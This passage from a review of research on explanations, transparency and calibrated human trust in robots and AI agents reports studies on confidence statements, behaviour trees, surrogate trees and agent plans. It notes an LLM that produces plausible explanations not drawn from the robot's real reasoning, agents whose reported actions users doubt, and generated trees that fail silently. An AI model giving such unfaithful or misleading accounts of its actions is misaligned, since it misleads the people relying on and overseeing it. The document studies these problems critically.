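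wrong recommendations followed = (compliance − correct decisions + error rate) ÷ 2

For the faulty robot without explanations, this gives (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) ÷ 2, or 9.5 per 100 recommendations. Since 16.7 per 100 were wrong, people followed about 57% of the wrong ones. A similar calculation gives under-reliance.

In a later experiment, *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military college each completed eight missions with a robot that was right about 12 of the 15 buildings (80%) in every mission. The robot stated its confidence in half of the missions. These statements raised trust from 2.99 to 5.07 out of 7 and correct decisions from 69% to 85.1%, while compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%.

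| Estimated from the published averages | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, faulty robot, verdict only | 57% | 22% |
| 2016, faulty robot, sensor readings | 34% | 9% |
| 2016, faulty robot, confidence | 28% | 4% |
| 2018, verdict only | About 100% | 14% |
| 2018, confidence | About 35% | 10% |

These are rough estimates. In the 2016 experiment, people who died repeated part of the search, so they may have met more or fewer errors than average. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) also describes that faulty robot as 80% accurate, not 83%. Using the 80% figure changes the estimates by less than four percentage points.

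In both experiments, explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, unlike in the worked example. As a simpler sign of calibration, Wang and colleagues note that compliance in 2018 ended up close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. That match proves little by itself, because someone who followed 78.9% of the recommendations at random would have made the correct decision only about 67% of the time. The students were correct 85.1% of the time because the recommendations they rejected were mostly wrong.

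### Calibration without understanding

The confidence statements worked because the robot's confidence helped indicate whether its verdict was right. When the faulty camera missed a gunman, another sensor sometimes detected a sign of danger, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its verdict. People could therefore adopt a rule such as ignoring any verdict with confidence below 75%. If the robot had been equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts, the statements would not have helped people tell them apart.

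The robot's confidence statements didn't explain how it reached its conclusions. It used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method that assigns probabilities to things the robot can't observe directly and picks the action with the best expected result. Yet participants in the 2018 study said they understood its decision making better when it stated its confidence (3.65 out of 7, compared with 2.75). But only 28% of those given confidence statements correctly identified which part needed repair, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Wang and colleagues suggest that people without the statements had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot.

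This fits poorly with the idea that understanding produces calibrated trust, since calibration improved here while knowledge of the fault got worse. It also suggests that different kinds of transparency have different uses. A person deciding whether to enter a building may need only a good confidence estimate, but a technician has to know that the camera is broken.

The equal trust ratings for the good and faulty robots may be more reasonable than they seem. Wang and colleagues point out that a faulty robot is more useful if it helps people tell when to doubt it. Sanneman separates local trust, which varies with the situation, from global trust in the system as a whole. People in the 2016 experiment seem to have calibrated their local trust well but their global trust poorly. That would help them during a mission, but their ratings would be a poor guide to which robot to buy.

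### Do the gains appear elsewhere?

Confidence statements do not always help. In an experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions using automated advice. A more transparent display helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice, but showing the system's confidence did not. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice in general. Wang and colleagues' participants had little information besides the robot's report, which may be why its stated confidence helped them so much.

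*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports smaller gains from explanations in ordinary language. They increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of input. But the explanations did not detectably change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them (p = 0.515). They made people slightly more likely to follow advice, with no sign that this depended on whether the advice was right. Following advice more often is enough to increase appropriate reliance when most of the advice is right.

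Some studies find that explanations reduce over-reliance and others do not, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that explanations work best in simple tasks where the advice is accurate. In harder tasks, explanations may lead people to look for evidence that fits the system's answer, especially under time pressure. Asking people for their own judgment first, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, can reduce over-reliance.

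These findings suggest that Wang and colleagues may have gotten better results because their explanations changed from building to building in a way that tracked the robot's errors. An explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong can make people agree more often without helping them recognize when the advice is right.

### What trust ratings reveal about behaviour

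People who say they trust a robot are somewhat more likely to follow it. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) analyzes data from 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. Those who followed its first recommendation in a new mission had reported more trust at the end of the previous mission than those who didn't (p = 0.0002 and p = 0.0011 for the two transitions between missions).

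Over a whole mission, though, trust was more closely related to making correct decisions than to following the robot:

| Correlation with trust reported after the mission | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people followed the robot | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| How often people decided correctly | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The people who reported the most trust had ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. A researcher who measured trust only by compliance would have recorded the rejection as distrust.

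Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may reflect how well a person knows when the robot is right. It may also reflect how well things turned out for that person. Gurney and colleagues re-analysed data from the 2016 experiment and a later one. The robots' recommendations followed a fixed script, so people's results differed only because their choices did. After allowing for the version of the robot and how often people followed it, those who chose correctly more often rated it as more benevolent, by about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale for one extra correct choice. There was weaker evidence of a similar link with ratings of the robot's ability, which is what Wang and colleagues meant by trust.

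Explanations might raise trust by showing people how the robot works, or by helping them survive the mission and so think better of the robot afterward. The ratings would look the same in either case, so they can't be used to determine why trust rose.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Users who found AI more explainable also reported more understanding, those who reported more understanding also reported more trust, and those who reported more trust also reported better calibration. All of these measures were self-reported, and the paper acknowledges that they can't show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

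### When a robot departs from the plan

People can lose trust in a robot that does something unexpected, even if it has made a good decision. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation prevents this. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. They first practised a route over a bridge. In the real mission, the robot turned off that route. It told half of the participants that it had found a faster way because the river had dried up, and told the others nothing.

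The new route then either got the team there two minutes early or led it into quicksand, and the mission failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness at four points along the way.

Trust stayed stable after the robot's turn if the robot explained it, but dropped if it did not, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was still 0.8 points at the end. The outcome had a larger effect than the explanation: final trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. This difference did not depend significantly on whether the robot had explained its turn (p = 0.445). The robot's messages did not increase people's workload.

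In the final ratings, people who had heard the explanation still lost trust when the mission failed, so they were not completely insensitive to the outcome. But the steady trust after the turn is not evidence that trust matched the robot's reliability. Nobody could tell at that point whether the route would work, and the same one-sentence explanation kept trust up whether the mission would succeed or fail. In the failed missions, the people who became suspicious of the silent robot turned out to be closer to the truth.

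Kox and colleagues still have a good reason to value the explanation. When a robot's decision is sound, people who lose trust only because they are confused may take over unnecessarily. But an explanation can also preserve trust when the decision is bad. If the delivery robot turns back and reports a low battery, the customer will probably believe it even if the gauge is stuck.

An experiment could separate calibration from reassurance only if some of the robot's reasons were bad in ways that people could notice, such as a claim that the river was dry just after heavy rain. People would also need to be able to choose whether to rely on the robot. Participants here had to stay close to it, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. The robot that explained itself was also the only one that spoke. Kox and colleagues doubt that the voice alone raised trust, because the robot's routine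 spoken updates in the practice mission had made no difference.

### When the robot and the user want different things

Kox and colleagues endorse two ways of handling a robot's departures from a plan. The robot can ask permission first, or people can agree beforehand on the conditions under which it may act alone. A behaviour tree suits the second option well because an agreed condition can become a node that anyone can check.

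Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) tested the first option in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*. Twenty people sat working on a puzzle, with a line taped about a metre away that they had been told no robot should cross. The humanoid robot Pepper needed to cross it to scan their work. Each person experienced four versions, in which Pepper either asked permission or crossed without asking, with or without an explanation.

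People trusted Pepper significantly more when it asked before crossing (p < 0.001), but explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.491). In interviews, several participants said an explanation should come before the robot does something unexpected. When Pepper crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards. For one participant, the explanation reduced the discomfort but did not make the behaviour acceptable.

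That response seems well calibrated, because Pepper had broken a rule that people expected it to follow, and an explanation did not make it more likely to respect the line next time. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit from explanations, and it measured trust only through questionnaires and interviews.

The results support having the robot give a short reason and make a request before it acts, rather than give a fuller account afterwards. They don't show that the user should always have the final say. If the delivery robot at 25% battery asked a customer whether it could recharge before bringing her parcel, she would probably appreciate being asked, but she might refuse and the robot could run out of power in a corridor.

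### Can the structure show where a robot will fail?

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that if people learn the conditions under which a robot may fail, they will trust it less where less trust is warranted. It recommends letting new users experience those limits before they use the robot unsupervised. An explicit control structure could reveal some of these conditions before the robot fails. For example, a supervisor can see from the delivery robot's original tree what happens when the dock is blocked, and so knows not to rely on the robot when pallets pile up there, even if it has completed every trip so far.

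Some evidence suggests that people can use a structure this way, at least to predict behaviour. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do on a highway, but not to decide when to let it drive. Each person made predictions before and after receiving the car's actual decision rules as a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. The tree improved predictions significantly more than text did (p < 0.001), although people rated text as more usable.

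Wang and colleagues' two robots show the main weakness of the argument. The robots made decisions in the same way and differed only in whether the camera worked. An accurate diagram of their logic would therefore have been identical for both, so people could not have used it to tell which robot they had.

Live readings on the diagram might have reduced over-reliance. If one node showed that the camera had detected no gunmen and the next showed that the microphone had picked up a suspicious conversation, a viewer could spot the conflict. The spoken sensor readings gave people the same information and did reduce over-reliance. The delivery robot has only one battery gauge, so its tree would show no conflict if the gauge got stuck.

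An experiment by Gurney and colleagues comes closer to testing explanations drawn from a structure. The robot learned as it went and represented its current policy as a decision tree. Some people heard the reason for each verdict, taken from the path through the tree. Others also heard what the robot had changed, or left unchanged, after comparing its verdict with the result. People who heard both followed the robot's verdicts more often and made more correct decisions than people who heard only the reasons or no explanation. But every version of the robot was meant to be equally able, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would trust a worse one less.

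None of these experiments showed people the full structure, varied how reliable the system was and measured how often they followed right and wrong advice:

| Experiment | Did people see or hear the decision logic? | Did reliability vary? | Could people reject the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | No | Yes, between robots | Yes |
| Kox and colleagues | One reason | Only the outcome | No |
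| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Yes, in full | Only whether the car crashed in an introductory video | There was no advice |
| Gurney and colleagues' learning robot | One path at a time | No | Yes |
| Apartment pricing | Yes, in full | Yes, between ordinary and odd apartments | Yes |

The apartment experiments come closest to testing this, but they used a linear model, not a robot. In most of the comparisons, seeing the model's logic made people worse at correcting its largest error.

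## What does explicit structure reveal when its parts are learned or generated?

The trees described so far mostly had simple, handwritten parts. Many newer robots combine a tree with neural networks, so what a reader can learn from the tree depends on what the networks do. Some designs use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text.

| Design | What the tree shows | What it hides |
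|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tree with neural networks as action nodes | Which network runs, and when | How the network moves the robot and how often it fails |
| Tree whose conditions depend on a vision-language model | The order of priorities and the result of each check | Why a check came out true or false |
| Tree that a language model writes and the robot executes | The complete logic for choosing actions | Why the model chose that logic |
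| Surrogate tree fitted to an opaque policy | An approximation of the policy | Where the approximation is wrong |

### Neural networks as action nodes

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written tree to control a simulated warehouse robot that delivers items while avoiding a forklift. The tree triggers an emergency stop if the robot isn't safe from the forklift. Otherwise, it runs one of three neural networks, called Move, Grasp and Place, which learn their movements by trial and error.

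The tree shows that Place takes over once the robot reaches the goal with its item, but not whether Place tends to drop the item too early. If Place does, the "Have item?" condition fails and the tree switches back to Grasp, so the robot has to repeat work.

Rietz and colleagues use the tree to prevent such setbacks. For each network, they work out which situations would not undo earlier progress. For Place, these are the situations in which Place would keep running or the job is finished. They train an estimator to predict whether an action will keep the robot within these situations, and the software blocks actions that probably won't. In simulation, robots trained this way performed better than robots trained with earlier methods and needed less experience to learn.

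Readers can therefore also see from the tree what each network is supposed to preserve. In theory, a tree will finish its task if every controller completes its step in finite time without undoing progress. But the estimator can be wrong, so the robot may still drop the item.

Testing each network separately is not enough either. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that learned skills work less well in a chain than alone. For example, the delivery robot's "Pick up parcel" might work whenever engineers park the robot squarely in front of the shelf, but fail when "Go to shelf" leaves it at an angle.

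### Conditions that depend on a learned judgement

*VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2025) describes a café robot built to clear cups from a table. If a cup contains liquid, the robot has to empty it before throwing it away. A language model writes the robot's behavior tree, including conditions in ordinary English such as "cup contains liquid". When the robot reaches one of these conditions, it sends the text and a camera image to GPT-4o, which answers yes or no and gives a one-sentence reason.

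Wake and colleagues ran ten trials, each with one cup of coffee and one empty cup. The robot put every cup in the bin, but it chose the right steps for both cups in only eight trials. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain in the empty cup for liquid, and the robot tried to pour it out. Someone who checked only the table and the bin afterwards would have missed both errors. A newer model than GPT-4o might have recognised the stains.

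The delivery robot could use the same method to check whether it has a parcel:

```
Deliver (sequence)
├─ "The robot is holding a parcel"   (model checks camera image)
├─ Go to customer
└─ Put down parcel
```

The priorities are as clear as before, with recharging ahead of delivering and delivering ahead of fetching. But suppose the battery is at 80%, the gripper is empty and a cardboard box is on the floor behind it. If the model mistakes the box for a parcel in the gripper, the condition returns Success and the robot drives to the customer with nothing to deliver.

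A live display would show the condition succeeding and "Go to customer" running, so an engineer could tell that the mistake happened in the parcel check and not in the order of the branches. The display would not show that the box caused the mistake. If the check used a simple pressure switch in the gripper, the engineer could look up the reading and the rule that turned it into Success. A vision-language model has no such rule, and its one-sentence reason may not describe what produced its answer. A causal search could show that a different answer would have kept the robot from leaving, but explaining the answer itself would require other tools.

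Learned conditions can also make a robot switch tasks unexpectedly, because a plain tree keeps re-checking them. If the model is right 99% of the time, the robot checks once a second during a one-minute trip, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Errors may instead cluster, since a stain that causes one wrong answer may cause another. A single wrong "no" would make the robot abandon the delivery and head for the shelf. Wake and colleagues' robot reduces this risk by making its visual checks only at particular points, such as after an action.

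### Trees that a language model writes

When a language model writes a tree and the robot executes it unchanged, the tree is the controller, so a reader can trust it to show how the robot selects its actions. The tree still may not do what the user asked for.

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, tested a system in which an AI coding agent writes behavior trees for a robot. The agent first queries the robot's software for the skills and branching nodes it may use. It can also receive templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn. After the agent writes a tree, the robot's software checks that it is well formed and uses only permitted nodes and existing skills with suitable parameters. If the tree fails this check, the agent can try again up to five times.

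The researchers compared Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, with Gemma4:31b, a smaller open one. The table gives the results for 60 simulated tasks in which a robot had to find, pick up or place objects.

| Model | Templates | First tree passed the check | Robot achieved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 85% | 50% |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 90% | 83% |

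The gap between the last two columns shows how little the check guarantees. Without templates, Gemma completed 11 of 12 tasks that required going to an object and picking it up, but none of the 12 that required searching for an object and placing it somewhere. In a separate set of 50 tasks with more varied wording, 10 of its trees ran to the end without achieving the goal. These failures are especially easy to miss because the robot doesn't report an error.

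Reading the tree could reveal some of these mistakes. When Salfity and colleagues asked a physical robot to pan back and forth, one tree made it spin continuously instead. They also gave the agent ten requests that the robot had no skills for, and it declined only five to seven, depending on the model and robot. For "call the elevator", it wrote a tree that made the robot drive somewhere and wait. Anyone who could read that tree would see that it had no step for calling an elevator.

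However, the system is for people who don't know how the robot works and may not be able to read trees. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the agent could summarise the tree before it runs, or that a person could inspect it, but leave both ideas to future work. A summary would be easier to read, but it could leave out a mistake the model had made in the tree.

A generated tree can also change after someone has read it. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small language model to write trees, which succeeded in about 90% of attempts at 52 simulated tasks without worked examples in the prompt. If an action or condition fails and the tree has no way to recover, the software prompts the model for a replacement branch, checks it and inserts it. If the delivery robot did this whenever a pallet blocked its dock, a supervisor who had studied the tree in the morning might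 by noon be using an outdated version to predict the robot's behaviour.

### How closely a surrogate tree matches the policy

A surrogate tree doesn't control the robot, so its value as an explanation depends on how closely it matches the policy that does. The usual measure of this, called fidelity, is how often the two choose the same action:

fidelity = situations in which tree and policy choose the same action ÷ situations tested

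Researchers should test the tree on situations they did not use to fit it. For continuous outputs such as steering angles, they can measure the average difference instead.

A surrogate can score highly and still make a serious error. Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot, and engineers test a surrogate on 10,000 of the network's decisions. The battery was low in only 100 of them, and each time the network chose to recharge. A surrogate with no Recharge branch could match the other 9,900 decisions and score 99%, but it would be wrong about every decision to recharge. A customer who relied on it would never expect the robot to turn back.

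Engineers can catch this error by reporting fidelity separately for each action or type of situation. Here the surrogate would score 100% with a normal battery and 0% with a low one. They can also give more weight to disagreements with worse consequences, so that wrongly predicting that the robot will stop for a person counts far more than wrongly predicting which side of a pillar it will pass.

Even separate scores don't cover situations missing from the test. If nobody ever blocked the dock while the network was running, the records contain no evidence of how the network would respond. The surrogate will still give an answer, which may be wrong. Engineers can create such situations in simulation and compare the surrogate with the network, but only for problems they think of.

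A surrogate tree can still give an engineer a useful overview for deciding what to test next. If the tree also performs well enough on the robot's tasks, the engineer can run it in place of the network, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters because the tree is now the controller.

### Did researchers test interpretability on people?

Papers that combine trees with language models often present readability as an advantage, but their evaluations mainly test how well the robot performs. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) report that their system turned commands into the right actions about 94% of the time. They set out to measure success, speed and robustness. A person could get the right action from the robot every time without understanding how the tree selected it.

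*Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes its generated trees as interpretable. The planned tests cover whether the trees are well formed, how they compare with those from other models, and whether they work on real robot arms. Wake and colleagues built an interface that displays the tree and lets users edit it, partly to improve transparency, but did not test it with users.

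These systems may well be easier to understand than a single large network, but the papers support that claim mainly by pointing to the tree's structure. Experiments with hand-written trees and state machines have shown that structure alone does not establish that people understand a robot.

### Explanations that bypass the controller

A robot can also give explanations that don't come from its controller. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), Sotomi, Kodi and Arab showed 30 students and faculty members a wheeled robot that described what it saw as it moved. With the explanations, reported trust was 16.7 percentage points higher, a difference of five people, and reported understanding was 23.3 points higher, a difference of seven.

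GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the explanations from descriptions of the camera image, not from the controller, and had no information about which route the robot had chosen or why. One model captioned the image, and a separate network produced a heatmap of the image's most relevant areas. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the caption and a summary of the heatmap, with instructions to begin with "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase".

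In the published algorithm, detecting a conflict with people nearby triggers both the explanation and a change of route. The explanation may therefore mention the right obstacle, but any match between its final phrase and the robot's actual route is coincidental. The system also produced explanations in tests where the robot was under manual control and had no route decisions of its own to explain.

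Timing was another problem, because the explanations took about 20 seconds on average to appear after the software started, while the autonomous runs lasted only 23 to 25 seconds. Sotomi and colleagues also compared the system's output with labels for 196 images and found that it was right 82% of the time. This tests how well the system interpreted a scene but doesn't show whether it gave the robot's reasons.

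The study therefore suggests that plausible descriptions can raise people's trust in a robot and their sense that they understand it, even when the descriptions don't report how the robot made its decision. The study did not test whether people could predict the robot better or tell when to doubt it. Fluent wording doesn't always have this effect, as the generated failure messages showed.

### Plans that software agents show their users

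Language-model agents that book flights or edit files often show users a plan. The plan may only partly control the agent, because the model still determines how the agent carries out each step.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into an action. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

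The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The share who trusted the flawed plans can be calculated from the published calibration scores.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
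| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the rate of correct outcomes ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan failed because it combined two transactions in one step and the agent carried out only one. Few people noticed the problem, although they could see the plan.

Judging the plan correctly would not always have been enough to predict the outcome. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed but usually worked. He and colleagues count people who trusted the flawed plan as miscalibrated, which seems harsh because they were asked about the outcome.

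Letting people edit the plans did not improve calibration. It raised success on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but people also made correct plans worse, and average plan quality fell slightly. Correcting the agent's actions raised success on the trip task from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. Being more involved also took more mental effort. Since everyone saw a plan, the study can't show whether seeing one increased their trust in the agent.

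In other studies, users could see the agent's steps as it worked. *ALLOY* (2025) describes a system that builds a tree of subtasks while the user demonstrates a task. Participants often looked at the tree, but most did not intervene during the demonstration, even when the system made mistakes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that splits its work into steps that users can check and change. The 16 participants found errors that a review at the end would have missed, and taking part also affected how well they understood the task. In *MUSE* (2026), a system that reorganised an agent's activity log and let users question and revise the agent's work appeared to increase their confidence and trust.

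People who regularly work with agents may overestimate how well they understand them. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73% of software practitioners believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it reported. A record of what the agent did can help settle such doubts.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, turned such records into diagrams. Their 20 participants reviewed completed tasks, sometimes with only the agent's chat, progress checklist and results, and sometimes also with a diagram of its steps and how data passed between them. With the diagram, they answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it. They also judged more often whether the agent had done the task properly:

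| Error in the agent's work | Correct judgements without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Did not save a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Added old customer reviews along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure, for instance by sending data to the wrong place, and less when the mistake was in the content. Similarly, the delivery robot's tree would not show that its model had mistaken a box for a parcel. People did best when they compared the diagram with the request and the results, while the two who checked only the diagram both judged wrongly.

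A language model drew these diagrams from the agent's log after the task, so they did not control the original run. The software limited the diagrams to actions in the log, and Wu and colleagues checked the system on the tasks used in the study. A diagram of a new task could still show the wrong connections between steps.

The diagrams reduced over-reliance in this study: people wrongly accepted the agent's work in 8 of 23 reviews with them and 16 of 23 without. But every task contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagrams also made people reject good work.
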